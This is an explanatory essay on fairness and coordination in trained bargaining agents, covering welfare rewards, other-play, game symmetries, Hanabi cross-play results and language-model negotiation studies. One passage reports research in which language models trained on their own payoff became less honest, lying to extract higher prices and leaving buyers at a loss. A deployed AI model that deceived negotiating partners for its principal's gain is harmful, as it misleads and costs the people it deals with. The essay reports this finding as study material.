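The developer also has to decide whether to average each agent's payoff over episodes before multiplying, or to multiply the payoffs in each episode and average the products. If a coin toss decides who gets 7 and who gets 3, the product is 21 in every episode, but the average payoffs are 5 and 5, with a product of 25. Fan and colleagues average the products because they don't want a policy to count as fair when it is unfair in every episode. The Nash bargaining solution uses expected payoffs, so a developer aiming for it should average first. If the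 developer averages the products instead, the coin toss in the asymmetric concert game scores no better than either concert alone. Averaging first also makes the best policy efficient to compute in small problems.

### Newer welfare rewards

One compromise is the *generalised Gini* function, a simple weighted sum that favours the more equal of two splits with the same total. It ranks the agents by payoff and gives the worst-off the largest weight. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists it among its training objectives. For two players with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the score is the average payoff minus a tenth of the gap, which combines a joint reward with a mild inequality penalty. An equal split of 10 scores 5, and a 7–3 split scores 4.6.

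*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) trains a team of agents on one shared score, chosen from a family of rules ranging from utilitarian to egalitarian. The agents update one after another, each accounting for the changes already made, and the paper proves that the shared score improves steadily. The method requires someone to coordinate all the agents' training, which rival companies are unlikely to accept.

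Rewarding agents for fairness does not always reduce their total payoff. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) combined altruism with proportional fairness, which maximises the sum of the logarithms of the payoffs and so ranks outcomes in the same order as the Nash product. In the apple-growing game Cleanup, agents of differing types achieved fairer and more efficient results with this objective than with the plain sum of payoffs. Maximising the plain sum tends to push agents into fixed roles, with some cleaning while others eat. Agents dividing a fixed amount cannot gain efficiency in this way.

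In *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) object that any single welfare score mixes efficiency with equality, so a higher score need not mean more equal treatment. They instead maximise the total payoff subject to a limit on inequality, and automatically raise the penalty while the agents exceed that limit. This approach suits bargaining, but their inequality measure fails when there are only two players. It compares how far each agent's payoff lies outside a tolerance band around the average, ignoring whether the payoff is above or below it. Two players are always equally far from their average, so the measure is zero even for a split of 10 and 0. A developer would need the signed version they suggest as an extension.

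### What happens when the partner will not move

If the partner's demand is fixed at 7, an agent that demands 3 scores 10 when rewarded for the sum, 21 for the product, and 3 for the minimum. If it demands more, it scores nothing under any of them. The agent therefore learns to demand 3 under all three rewards. It would learn the same from a selfish reward, which also gives it 3 for that demand and nothing for a higher one, so in a single round the principal gets no less by rewarding joint welfare.

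The extra loss arises in repeated play, where refusing a bad split may teach the partner to ask for less. Suppose the partner will lower its demand to 5 after enough refusals. The table compares what an agent loses in each round it refuses with what it gains in each later round of equal division, weighting all rounds equally.

| Reward | Lost per refusal | Gained per later round | Later rounds needed to repay one refusal |
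|---|---|---|---|
| **Own payoff** | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Mixed, w = ¼** | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| **Sum** | 10 | 0 | Never repaid |
| **Product of each round's payoffs** | 21 | 4 | 5.25 |
| **Minimum** | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

An agent rewarded for the sum has no reason to refuse an unequal split, however long the game lasts, because an equal split is worth no more to it. A partner that keeps learning can discover this and demand 7 in every later round. An agent rewarded for the minimum has the same incentive to resist as a selfish agent, because it is the worse-off player. Rewarding the product gives an incentive between these two. If the developer scores the product over the whole game instead of round by round, it takes about 11 later rounds to make up for each refusal.

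A frozen agent that always demands 5 avoids this problem, whatever reward it was trained on. The risk is greatest for agents that respond to their partner's earlier moves, because they can learn that giving way restores the joint total.

### Experiments with prosocial agents

The early success of prosocial rewards came from a game in which the players want the same outcome. In a *Stag Hunt*, two players do best by hunting together, but a player who hunts alone does badly, so each may settle for foraging. Suppose each player gets 2 from a joint hunt, 1 from foraging and −2 from hunting alone. A selfish agent hunts only if it thinks its partner is at least 75 per cent likely to join in. If the agent gives equal weight to its own and its partner's rewards (w = ½), the threshold falls to 37.5 per cent.

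Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that making even one player more prosocial enlarges the range of starting beliefs from which both learn to hunt. In their two-player simulations, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two, so a developer could gain by making only its own agent prosocial. But in a five-player game where the lowest effort by any player determined the result, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and that selfish play is better if the partner won't adapt.

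The Stag Hunt was easy because both hunters rank the equilibria in the same order, but two bargainers rank them in opposite orders.

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, tested prosocial rewards in a negotiation. Two agents divided peppers, cherries and strawberries without knowing how much the other valued each kind. When they could exchange strings of arbitrary symbols, pairs trained on the sum of their rewards obtained 99 per cent of the largest possible joint reward. Pairs in which each agent was trained on its own reward obtained 75 per cent and sent almost no information.

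The prosocial pairs invented a code in which one agent described its values and the other worked out the best division. This code was a convention that did not carry over from one pair to another. Even when Cao and colleagues trained one agent with a community of partners, different partners used the symbols differently, with correlations between −0.22 and 0.27. Rewarding joint welfare removed the conflict of interest, but the agents still had to settle on a shared language.

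Cao and colleagues also trained a selfish agent within a community of ten partners, of which one or five were prosocial, and measured how much it took from the prosocial ones. If it moved second and could exchange symbols, it ended up with everything it valued. With only proposals to exchange, it got 76 to 88 per cent of the value available to it when it could not recognise its partners, and at least 95 per cent when each partner carried a name tag. The prosocial agents were learning throughout and could have stopped conceding, but their reward gave them little reason to, because it counted the selfish agent's gains as their own.

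### Where language models start

Joint welfare matters more when the total gain is not fixed. In a rental contract, the rent only moves money between landlord and tenant, but agreeing on a lease length can leave both better off if it matters a lot to one and little to the other. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticPay, a benchmark of such negotiations with 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and apartment rental, some with several buyers or sellers.

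They ran five models available in spring 2026 without further training. The models nearly always reached a deal, but on average left 33 to 43 per cent of the possible joint gain unclaimed. For each model, at most 8.9 per cent of agreements were both fair and close to efficient. The fairness test was lenient. It required the product of the two shares to be at least 0.20, so a 7–3 split of the full gain would pass. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to full efficiency most often, in 21.2 per cent of its agreements, but most of those were lopsided. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest overall score, 42.3 out of 100.

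Developers have a good reason to train bargaining agents on their own principal's payoff, because without training the agents may give ground too easily. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that an untrained small model often did this, treating agreement as valuable in itself. In simulated job interviews, training raised the share of agreements that gave the worker their favourite workplace from 39 per cent to about 70 per cent. Sellers in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* also learned to open with high demands. The two largest models began with contracts worth about 0.75 to them on a scale from 0 to 1 and settled for about 0.13 less.

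However, self-interested training can damage both honesty and joint welfare. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) used two learning algorithms to train the model Qwen3-8B on its own share of the gain in a game similar to the demand game. A buyer and a seller each send a price and a message at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Otherwise they can try again for a few rounds, and both get nothing if they never agree. Another model rated Qwen3-8B's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4.

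| Agent trained | Shift in price, as a share of the gain from trade | Change in its honesty |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer only** | 45 to 46 per cent lower | −0.35 to −0.36 |
| **Seller only** | 35 to 47 per cent higher | −0.44 to −0.72 |

With one algorithm, the trained seller's average price exceeded the most the buyer should have paid, so the untrained buyer lost money. When the same model trained against itself in both roles, prices moved in the seller's favour instead of settling at an equal split, and the agents closed fewer deals. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that the loss of joint welfare reached 14 per cent of the possible gain when a trained seller faced an untrained buyer, and was about 7 or 8 per cent when both agents were trained.

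They did not train any agents on joint welfare. In this game, the price cancels out when the two payoffs are added, so an agent rewarded for the sum would get the same reward even at a price where its principal loses money. The product of the payoffs avoids this problem because it is negative when one side loses and the other gains.

### Language models trained on the sum

A joint reward can make language models agree. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trained models on a collective score from a judge model, with a score of zero if talks failed. The average number of rounds to agreement fell from about 2.3 to 1.9, and the gains came mostly from avoiding poor negotiations.

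Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, went further and paired negotiators trained on the sum of both agents' rewards with selfish ones. In their repeated game, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins each round. Each agent has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands determine who values each coin at 10 and who at 1. The agents exchange messages, then make their claims. If the claims total more than ten, the game scales them down in proportion, so negotiations never break down as they can in the demand game.

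The agents' total payoff is largest when all the coins always go to the agent that values them more. Over many rounds this is also fair, because each agent is equally likely to value them more. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with eight random seeds to maximize either the agents' combined payoff or its own. They also tried *Advantage Alignment*, a method that rewards reciprocity. The table gives the average payoff per round to the method in each row.

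| | Partner trained on the sum | Partner trained on own payoff | Partner trained with Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| **Own payoff** | 50.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

Two agents trained on the sum of both agents' rewards each earned nearly the maximum of 50. Against a selfish partner, the same agents earned only 17.5, 10 less than a selfish agent would have earned. An agent that stuck to its cooperative claims would have averaged 25 even against a partner that always claimed every coin, so the selfish partners' messages or earlier moves probably led the cooperative agents to lower their claims.

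These results form a Prisoner's Dilemma for developers who can choose only between rewarding an agent for the sum of both payoffs and rewarding it for its own. Each developer does better with the selfish reward whatever the other chooses, but both do worse if both choose it than if both choose the sum. A developer has good reason to train on the sum only when it also controls the partner or can rely on the partner's developer to train on the sum too.

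Advantage Alignment instead makes the weight on the partner's payoff depend on recent history. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turned out than the agent's average. The method reinforces actions that help the partner when the agent's own recent advantages have been positive, and actions that hurt the partner when they have been negative. The agent can therefore refuse a bad split without losing reward for doing so. In the table, an agent trained this way loses little to a selfish partner, and the best reply to it is to use the same method. Selfish learners trained against frozen copies of these agents ended up cooperating.

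Two of the eight seeds ended in greedy play, so the method is less reliable than it appears from the averages. The experiment also did not test compatibility. The researchers always paired agents with the same seed number, and because the game scales down excessive claims, it cannot show whether two conventions would clash.

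## Removing arbitrary conventions with other-play

Even with a fair reward, separate training runs can produce agents with incompatible conventions, because several conventions may earn that reward equally well. Other-play trains an agent with randomly relabelled copies of itself, so the agent doesn't benefit from conventions that depend on arbitrary labels.

Hu and colleagues designed other-play for a problem they call *zero-shot coordination*. In this problem, several developers agree on a training method but train their agents separately, and the agents then have to work together with no time to adapt. The developers can't agree beforehand on which of several equivalent actions their agents will use.

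### Symmetries and the training loop

A *symmetry* of a game is a relabelling of its situations, observations and actions that leaves the consequences and rewards unchanged. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to reach the middle of a room. Turning the map upside down and swapping the actions "up" and "down" produces the same task.

If φ is a symmetry and π is a policy, φ(π) is the policy that behaves in the same way under the new labels. Self-play looks for the pair of policies π₁ and π₂ with the highest expected return, J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises

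J_OP(π) = average over all symmetries φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

The average weights every symmetry equally, including the one that changes nothing. Hu and colleagues prove that this average equals the return two agents would get if each independently picked a random relabelling of its own policy.

Other-play requires no new learning algorithm. At the start of each episode, the training program draws a relabelling for each agent separately. It translates everything an agent observes into that agent's labels and translates the agent's actions back before carrying them out. Neither agent can tell which labels the other is using, so they benefit only from behaviour that works under every relabelling.

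### Levers and Hanabi

In the simplest demonstration, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. A match scores 1 on any of nine levers and 0.9 on the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 in training, but two agents from different runs pick the same one only a ninth of the time, for an expected score of 0.11. Other-play shuffles the partner's labels for those nine levers during training, so an agent that favours one of them averages only 0.11 there too. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent, so shuffling never moves it and both agents learn to pull it.

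Hu and colleagues also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give limited hints about colour and number. Swapping the labels of the five colours doesn't change the game. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method, varying the random seed and the neural network.

| Training method | Score in self-play | Score in cross-play |
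|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **Other-play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **Self-play with auxiliary task** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **Other-play with auxiliary task** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The auxiliary task was to predict whether each of the agent's own cards was safe to play or discard, which encouraged agents to act on facts about the cards instead of private codes. Other-play improved cross-play both with and without this task, with almost no loss in self-play. But some codes survived. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which means the same thing when the colours are swapped.

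Twenty members of a board game club also played with the best other-play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and with a leading self-play agent, averaging 9.15. These results date from 2020, and later methods have improved on the cross-play scores.

### Swapping roles in the demand game

Hu and colleagues studied only games in which all players receive the same reward. The following analysis of the demand game is derived from their method, not from experiments.

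Demands of 3, 5 and 7 have different payoffs, so relabelling them would change the game. Only swapping the players leaves it unchanged. The original version of other-play does not include player swaps, so in the demand game it would be the same as self-play. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* gives a generalised version that includes them. Each agent draws its role independently, so both may act as player 1 in the same episode.

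Suppose two agents have learned that player 1 demands 7 and player 2 demands 3. Four combinations of roles are then equally likely.

| Roles drawn | Demands | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 and player 2** | 7 and 3 | 7, 3 |
| **Player 2 and player 1** | 3 and 7 | 3, 7 |
| **Both player 1** | 7 and 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Both player 2** | 3 and 3 | 3, 3 |

Each agent averages 3.25. If both roles demand 5, each agent gets 5 whatever it draws. No other policy does as well, because the agents can average 5 each only if they use the full pie of 10 in every episode. An agent that sometimes demands 3 or 7 will sometimes meet a copy making the same demand, which leaves some or all of the pie unused. Other-play therefore selects the equal split, and agents from separate runs will be compatible if their training finds this policy.

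Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, relate role-swapping to an older idea about fairness, the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". People who do not know which position they will occupy have a reason to want no position to be much worse than the rest. An agent trained with other-play has a similar reason in practice, because it will play the bad role as often as the good one.

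No partner can gain by departing from the equal split, but one that is already committed to demanding 7 still causes a breakdown. In repeated games, two agents that always divide the pie equally rarely see a demand of 7, and the other-play objective does not determine how they should respond to one. Agents from different runs could therefore share the same convention but differ in how readily they give in to a partner that keeps demanding 7.

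### Other-play with separate rewards

The comparison between 3.25 and 5 assumes that one developer chooses the policy for both agents. In practice, each agent may instead learn to increase its own payoff. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2026) extends other-play to this case by having each agent maximise its own expected return while all agents' labels are shuffled.

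In the demand game, this version also undermines the lopsided convention. Against a partner that demands 3 and 7 equally often, an agent earns 3.5 by always demanding 7, more than the 3.25 it gets by following the convention. But self-interested learners may then settle on the equilibrium in which both randomise between 3 and 7 and earn only 3. Neither gains by switching to 5, which earns 2.14 against a partner randomising this way.

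The outcome depends on where the learners start. If both begin by choosing at random, a demand of 5 earns 3.33 on average, against 3 for a demand of 3 and 2.33 for a demand of 7, so they should move towards the equal split. A developer can also train several times and keep the run with the highest return under random roles, since a return of 5 is easy to tell from a return of 3.

In Seier and colleagues' experiments, up to 1,000 agents in a social network guessed which of two answers was true, and earned rewards for being right and for agreeing with their neighbours. Without other-play, agents that cared about agreement could all have settled on the same first guess before seeing any evidence. The incentives were mixed, but the agents were not dividing anything, so no agent's gain had to come out of another's share. The study therefore shows that other-play can be used when agents have separate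 rewards, but provides little evidence about whether it would produce fair bargains.

### When the players cannot meet in the middle

In the symmetric concert game, the players get (3, 2) at Bach and (2, 3) at Stravinsky, so neither concert gives them equal payoffs. Swapping both the players and the concerts leaves the game unchanged. Each agent then chooses between its own favourite and its partner's, and the two meet only if exactly one of them chooses its partner's favourite.

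An agent that has learned "we both go to Bach" insists on its favourite in one role and gives way in the other. With independent roles, two such agents meet half the time and average 1.25 each. Other-play can do no better in a single round, because if each agent insists with probability f, each earns 5f(1 − f) on average, which peaks at 1.25 when f is ½. Agents trained on their own rewards insist three fifths of the time and average slightly less, at 1.2.

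The policy that earns 1.25 is also exploitable. A partner that always insists on its favourite meets the other-play agent half the time, so it averages 1.5 while the agent averages 1. If both developers make their agents insist for this reason, neither agent gets anything.

Even so, respecting the symmetry can be much better than ignoring it. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1, while both lose 10 if they crash. In the equilibrium that treats the drivers alike, each swerves 90 per cent of the time and loses an average of 0.1 (the paper prints this as a gain). If each driver instead plays its preferred equilibrium, both go straight and lose 10.

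### Public coins

In the concert game, a coin toss that both players can see doubles each player's average payoff to 2.5 and removes their reason to insist on the concert they prefer.

| How the agents choose | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Both use other-play without a coin** | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| **Agent uses other-play, partner insists** | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Both follow a public coin** | 2.5 | 2.5 |
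| **Agent follows the coin, partner insists** | 1 | 1.5 |

Insisting still earns the partner 1.5, but following the coin now earns it 2.5. This is a *correlated equilibrium*, meaning nobody gains by ignoring the signal as long as the others follow it. The agent still does badly if its partner insists, so the coin helps only against partners that respond to their own incentives.

Learning agents can discover how to use a shared signal. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) simulated fisheries with up to 64 independent learners, each of which knew only its own past actions and rewards. When the agents could all see a repeating sequence of arbitrary numbers, comparable to a calendar date, they learned to vary their fishing with it, for example by taking turns. Their combined payoff rose by 258 per cent on average. The agents' interests conflict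 in this game, because each keeps its own catch but all of them lose when the fish stock shrinks. However, the agents learned together, so the experiment does not show whether agents from separate runs would interpret the signal in the same way.

Pairs of agents trained separately may well not agree on what the coin means. One pair of concertgoers could learn that heads means Bach and another that heads means Stravinsky, and agents from the two pairs would then never meet. Swapping heads and tails is a symmetry of the game, so full other-play would also shuffle the faces of the coin and make it useless. The developers therefore have to agree on what the coin means, or use a device that displays the name of a concert. Tewolde and colleagues mention a device that names the choice directly in a colour-matching game. It picks one of the equally good colours at random for both players, which favours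 no colour and still prevents a mismatch.

Agents can sometimes create a signal during the game. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) had two agents point at cards for seven steps and then privately choose one of five. The agents were rewarded if they chose the same card. Other-play prevents a convention such as "always choose green" but gives the agents no way to settle on a card. The researchers let each agent observe which part of the scene its partner was attending to, and trained both to attend to the same objects. Agents trained this way had the highest cross-play scores in the card game and in two harder tasks.

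All three tasks were fully cooperative. In a bargaining game, an agent could keep its attention on its own favourite outcome, so the signal would work more like a demand than a coin flip.

### Games with no symmetry to use

Other-play doesn't help in the asymmetric concert game, where the outcomes are (4, 1) and (2, 2). Swapping the players would turn (4, 1) into (1, 4), which isn't a possible outcome. The only relabelling available changes nothing, so other-play reduces to self-play, as Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) note in *Expected Return Symmetries*. Developers who follow different fairness rules will therefore still train incompatible agents.

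A tiny difference between the players has the same effect. If player 1 received a bonus of 0.01 for every agreement, the demand game would no longer be exactly symmetric, and training could settle on 7 and 3 again. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* gives an example from a cooperative lever game in which the only difference between the two agents is that one has an extra task in the last round. Other-play uses this difference to decide which agent should switch levers after a failed first attempt, although the extra task is irrelevant to that decision. In bargaining, an agent could learn to demand 7 because of an equally irrelevant feature of its role.

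A developer could avoid this by treating nearly symmetric games as symmetric. Tewolde and colleagues leave a general theory of approximate symmetry to future work, but they describe a case in which this approach seems reasonable. Two players who name the same colour each receive a payoff of 10 if it is red, and 11.9, 12 or 12.1 if it is one of three other colours. They cite the economist Eric van Damme's argument that slight uncertainty about the payoffs may be reason enough for both players to choose red.

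The scale of the payoffs also determines whether a game counts as symmetric. If each unit of pie is worth twice as much to player 1, swapping the players changes the payoffs. Dividing each player's payoffs by the most that player could get restores the symmetry. Other-play then gives each player 5 units, as the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules do. A developer who thinks player 1 really benefits twice as much would reject this rescaling, and would have no symmetry for other-play to use.

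### Why the optimality proof does not cover bargaining

Hu and colleagues offer a proof that other-play is the best method for developers to agree on. If one developer uses it, the other cannot do better by using a different method, and no other pair of methods with this property scores higher. Without labels, a method must be equally likely to choose any relabelled version of a policy, and other-play finds the policy that does best under that condition.

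The proof assumes that the agents share one reward, so whatever is best for the pair is best for each agent. That is not true in the concert game, where the best reply to an other-play agent is to insist. In the demand game, the conclusion holds even without a shared reward, because a self-interested agent's best reply to a demand of 5 is also to demand 5.

The proof has a gap even when the reward is shared. It assumes that other-play has only one best policy, or at least that all its best policies are compatible. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* gives a counterexample, a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the agents earn 1 if they choose the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. Each sees the other's choice after the first round. They can only guess in the first round, but if they match, both can repeat their choice or both can switch,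 and either rule guarantees a match in the second round.

Each rule earns 0.5 on average with a partner that follows the same one. An agent that repeats and an agent that switches always fail to coordinate after a successful first round, so together they average −0.5. In the experiments, different runs of other-play learned different rules. The paper suggests that the same flaw may explain part of the gap of more than 8 points that remained between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi without the auxiliary task.

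Repeated bargaining creates ties of the same kind. Suppose two other-play agents play the symmetric concert game twice. If they meet in the first round, they can both return to the same concert or both switch to the other one. Either rule gives an agent an average of 3.125 over the two rounds if its partner follows the same rule. If one agent stays and the other switches, each averages only 1.875, because whenever they meet in the first round, they go to different concerts in the second.

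The paper's remedy is *tie-breaking*. Each developer trains up to 32 policies, scores them with a shared, fixed function, and keeps the highest-scoring one. In the experiments, this function was a neural network with random weights, so the scores served only to steer developers toward the same choice. This produced nearly perfect cross-play in two small games. But the paper rejects tie-breaking as a general solution, because developers who can agree on an arbitrary function have in effect agreed on an arbitrary convention. It proposes letting developers share general ideas about training, but not code, parameters or random seeds.

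In bargaining, fairness offers a less arbitrary way to break some ties. Two agents that meet at the same concert twice end up with 6 and 4, while two that switch concerts end up with 5 each. A developer could therefore keep the policy with the smallest average gap between the players' totals, but other developers would have to adopt the same rule.

The learning algorithm should also be able to learn a random policy, because the best policy under the generalised version of other-play may be random. In the concert game, for example, each agent should insist exactly half the time. An algorithm that always ends with one fixed action per situation can't represent that policy. The experiments with lever games used a policy gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly.

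### Finding the symmetries

Hu and colleagues assume that the developer already knows the game's symmetries. These are easy to see in the demand game, but a negotiation over dozens of contract terms may have many that are hard to spot. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding a game's symmetries, even with two players, is in general as hard as *graph automorphism*, the problem of finding ways to rearrange a network so that it looks the same. The problem is much easier if the developer considers only swaps of players that don't relabel the actions. A computer can then solve it in time that grows moderately with the size of the game's payoff table. The swap in the demand game is of this kind, but the one in the concert game isn't, because it also exchanges the concerts.

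Muglich and colleagues let agents learn symmetries from experience. Their *expected-return symmetries* are relabellings that turn the best policies into other equally good policies, even if the relabellings change the rules of the game. A developer first trains several agents by self-play and freezes them. A second round of learning then searches for relabellings of the agents' observations and actions that keep their scores high, and other-play uses these relabellings.

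In Hanabi, agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 4.02 in cross-play. Other-play raised this to 8.61 with all 120 rearrangements of the colours and to 21.64 with 11 learned relabellings, while self-play scores stayed close to 24 throughout. These scores are not comparable with Hu and colleagues' because the underlying algorithm differed. In the cooking game OvercookedV2, the learned relabellings raised cross-play from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162 to 28, so the agents lost most of what they could achieve with a familiar partner. The method also fails in the game with two levers and two rounds, where no relabelling turns "repeat" into "switch".

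Both of these games have a shared reward. A developer who applied other-play to bargaining would have to decide which returns a relabelling must preserve. If only the total must be preserved, every exact split of the pie is worth 10, and a relabelling that turns 5 and 5 into 7 and 3 nearly qualifies. Other-play would then treat the fair split and the uneven one as interchangeable. Requiring a relabelling to preserve each player's payoff, while still allowing the two players to be swapped, avoids this.

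Developers may not need to identify symmetries. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) studies an ordinary learning algorithm with an unusually large bonus for *entropy*, the randomness of an agent's choices. The bonus discourages an agent from arbitrarily favouring one of several equivalent actions. After training, the agent always takes its most probable action. Benintendi and colleagues report that this method has the best Hanabi score for cross-play between seeds. The original paper acknowledges that in some cooperative games the method can't find the best policy that respects the symmetries.

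By simple arithmetic, the method should work in the demand game and fail in the concert game. A strong bonus keeps both bargainers close to random, and the best demand against a random partner is 5. Demanding 5 therefore becomes the most probable action for both, and they split the pie equally. In the concert game, a self-interested agent with a random partner earns 1.5 by insisting and 1 by giving way. Insisting becomes the most probable action for both, so they never meet once the randomness is gone.

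### Language models that cannot communicate

Language models face the same problem without having trained for the particular game, and they can use names, positions and cultural associations, which other-play is designed to discard. These cues can make one option stand out even when its payoff is no higher than the others'. Schelling called such options *focal points*.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* directly tested how language models handle conflicting interests. Its single-round games included the battle of the sexes and Chicken, and each model knew that its partner was a copy of itself. The researchers rotated the order of the options so that models that habitually chose the first one would not appear to be coordinating. A score of 1 meant the best joint outcome, 0 meant the payoff of a baseline equilibrium, and −1 meant the worst joint outcome.

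Knowing that the partner reasons identically helps when both players should do the same thing, but can hurt when one should insist and the other give way. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four of the seven game types, but only between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three, which included the battle of the sexes. The small open-weight model Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in the battle of the sexes, which is close to constant failure. These scores measure only the joint payoff, so they do not show whether the same player kept getting its favourite outcome.

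Hayler and colleagues tried to apply the idea behind other-play to language models through the prompt. They told models to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, and gave them two tests: whether a different signal would have worked equally well, and whether the players' roles could be reversed. With this prompt, Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six of nine tasks and GPT-5.2 in five. The prompt helped less when the models wrote their strategies as code. It also made some models too cautious, so they took a safe option when they could have formed a convention during the game.

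All nine tasks were fully cooperative. In the demand game, the test for reversible roles would rule out 7 and 3 and allow 5 and 5, the same choice other-play makes. In the concert game, it would rule out both concerts and leave the model without a safe alternative.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test to a demand game. Most of its tasks are purely cooperative, such as choosing the same answer as an unseen partner, but its Bargaining Table adds a conflict of interest. Two players have positions on a board of 81 squares, and each privately assigns every disk on the board to itself or to the other player. If both assign a disk to the same player, that player gets the disk's value; otherwise, both lose a fifth of that value. Any division of the disks is an equilibrium if both players choose it.

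The researchers matched two sizes of the open-weight model GPT-oss with recorded choices by university students. The table shows average payoffs with the plain prompt and with one that told the model to be greedy.

| Model and prompt | Model's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-oss-20B, plain** | 28.47 | 18.81 |
| **GPT-oss-120B, plain** | 28.53 | 32.03 |
| **GPT-oss-20B, greedy** | 25.25 | 15.00 |
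| **GPT-oss-120B, greedy** | 27.32 | 31.51 |

Aharon and colleagues conclude that larger models bargain and coordinate better, and the larger model contested fewer disks. With the plain prompt, however, nearly all of the gain went to the human side, so the larger model's principal gained little. Telling either model to be greedy lowered its own payoff. Giving the models more time to reason did not reliably help.

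The models behaved most like a simple strategy that assigns each disk to the nearest player. Distance does not affect the payoffs, so other-play would treat two disks of equal value as interchangeable and could not use their positions to divide them. A focal point can therefore settle a division that other-play leaves open, but only if both sides find the same feature salient. On cooperative questions that people in Nottingham had answered, the models favoured central options while people drew on a wider range of cues, and the models coordinated clearly less well. Asking the models for the most culturally relevant answer closed the gap. In bargaining, a focal point can also favour one side, since a player who sits near the valuable disks will get more of them.

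## Training against a varied population of partners

Other-play needs symmetries, and many negotiations have none. A developer can instead train an agent against many different partners, so that it cannot rely on the habits of any one of them. But the developer has to choose the partners, and in bargaining that choice largely determines how much the agent learns to demand.

### Assembling the partners

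A developer can build the population from separate training runs, which produce partners with different conventions, and add less skilled partners by saving copies partway through each run. Training with other rewards, such as an inequality penalty or a joint-welfare score, produces partners that follow different standards of fairness. The developer can also script simple partners with rules such as "always demand 7" or "demand 7, then drop to 5 after two refusals".

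The developer freezes these partners and trains one new agent, drawing a partner at random for each episode. With K partners, all equally likely, the agent's policy π maximises

(1/K) × [J(π, π₁) + J(π, π₂) + … + J(π, π_K)]

Here J(π, π₁) is the agent's average payoff with the first partner, and so on. *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) uses this objective for cooperative games, where both players receive the same reward. In bargaining, J is the agent's own payoff. The developer then tests the agent on partners held out of training, ideally from a source not used for the training population.

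An agent can respond to such a mixture by learning the one policy that does best on average and using it with every partner, which is a *fixed best response*. It can also work out during play what type of partner it has and adjust its demands. Only the first is possible in a single round of the demand game, because the agent must choose its demand before seeing the partner act.

### How the mix of partners sets the demand

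Suppose each partner in the population has its own fixed demand. The table shows the average payoff of each demand against three mixes of partners, with the best in bold.

| Partners demanding 3, 5 and 7 | Agent demands 3 | Agent demands 5 | Agent demands 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20%, 30%, 50%** | **3.0** | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| **20%, 60%, 20%** | 3.0 | **4.0** | 1.4 |
| **80%, 10%, 10%** | 3.0 | 4.5 | **5.6** |

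The agent learns to demand less than half in the first population, half in the second and more than half in the third. As before, demanding 5 earns more on average than demanding 3 only while fewer than 40 per cent of the partners demand 7.

Each population has a single best demand, so every training run against it should end on that demand, whatever the random seed. This removes the arbitrariness of self-play, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting agents will bargain well with each other. Two agents trained against the first population both demand 3 and leave 4 units unclaimed, while two trained against the third both demand 7 and get nothing. Only agents trained against the second population divide the whole pie between them.

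Training with the first population also makes the agent exploitable. It accepts 3 from anyone, including partners that would have settled for 5, so a new partner trained against it will learn to take 7. A developer who expects many hard bargainers in the market might choose such a mix out of caution, but this would train the agent to give in to all of them.

A developer can partly correct a bad mix by adding each newly trained agent to the population and training again. For example, suppose the population starts with ten partners, of which two demand 3, three demand 5 and five demand 7. The first three agents trained demand 3. Once they are added, a demand of 5 earns 3.08 on average while a demand of 3 still earns 3, so the fourth agent demands 5. Every later agent also demands 5, because each agent that demands 5 makes that demand more profitable for the next.

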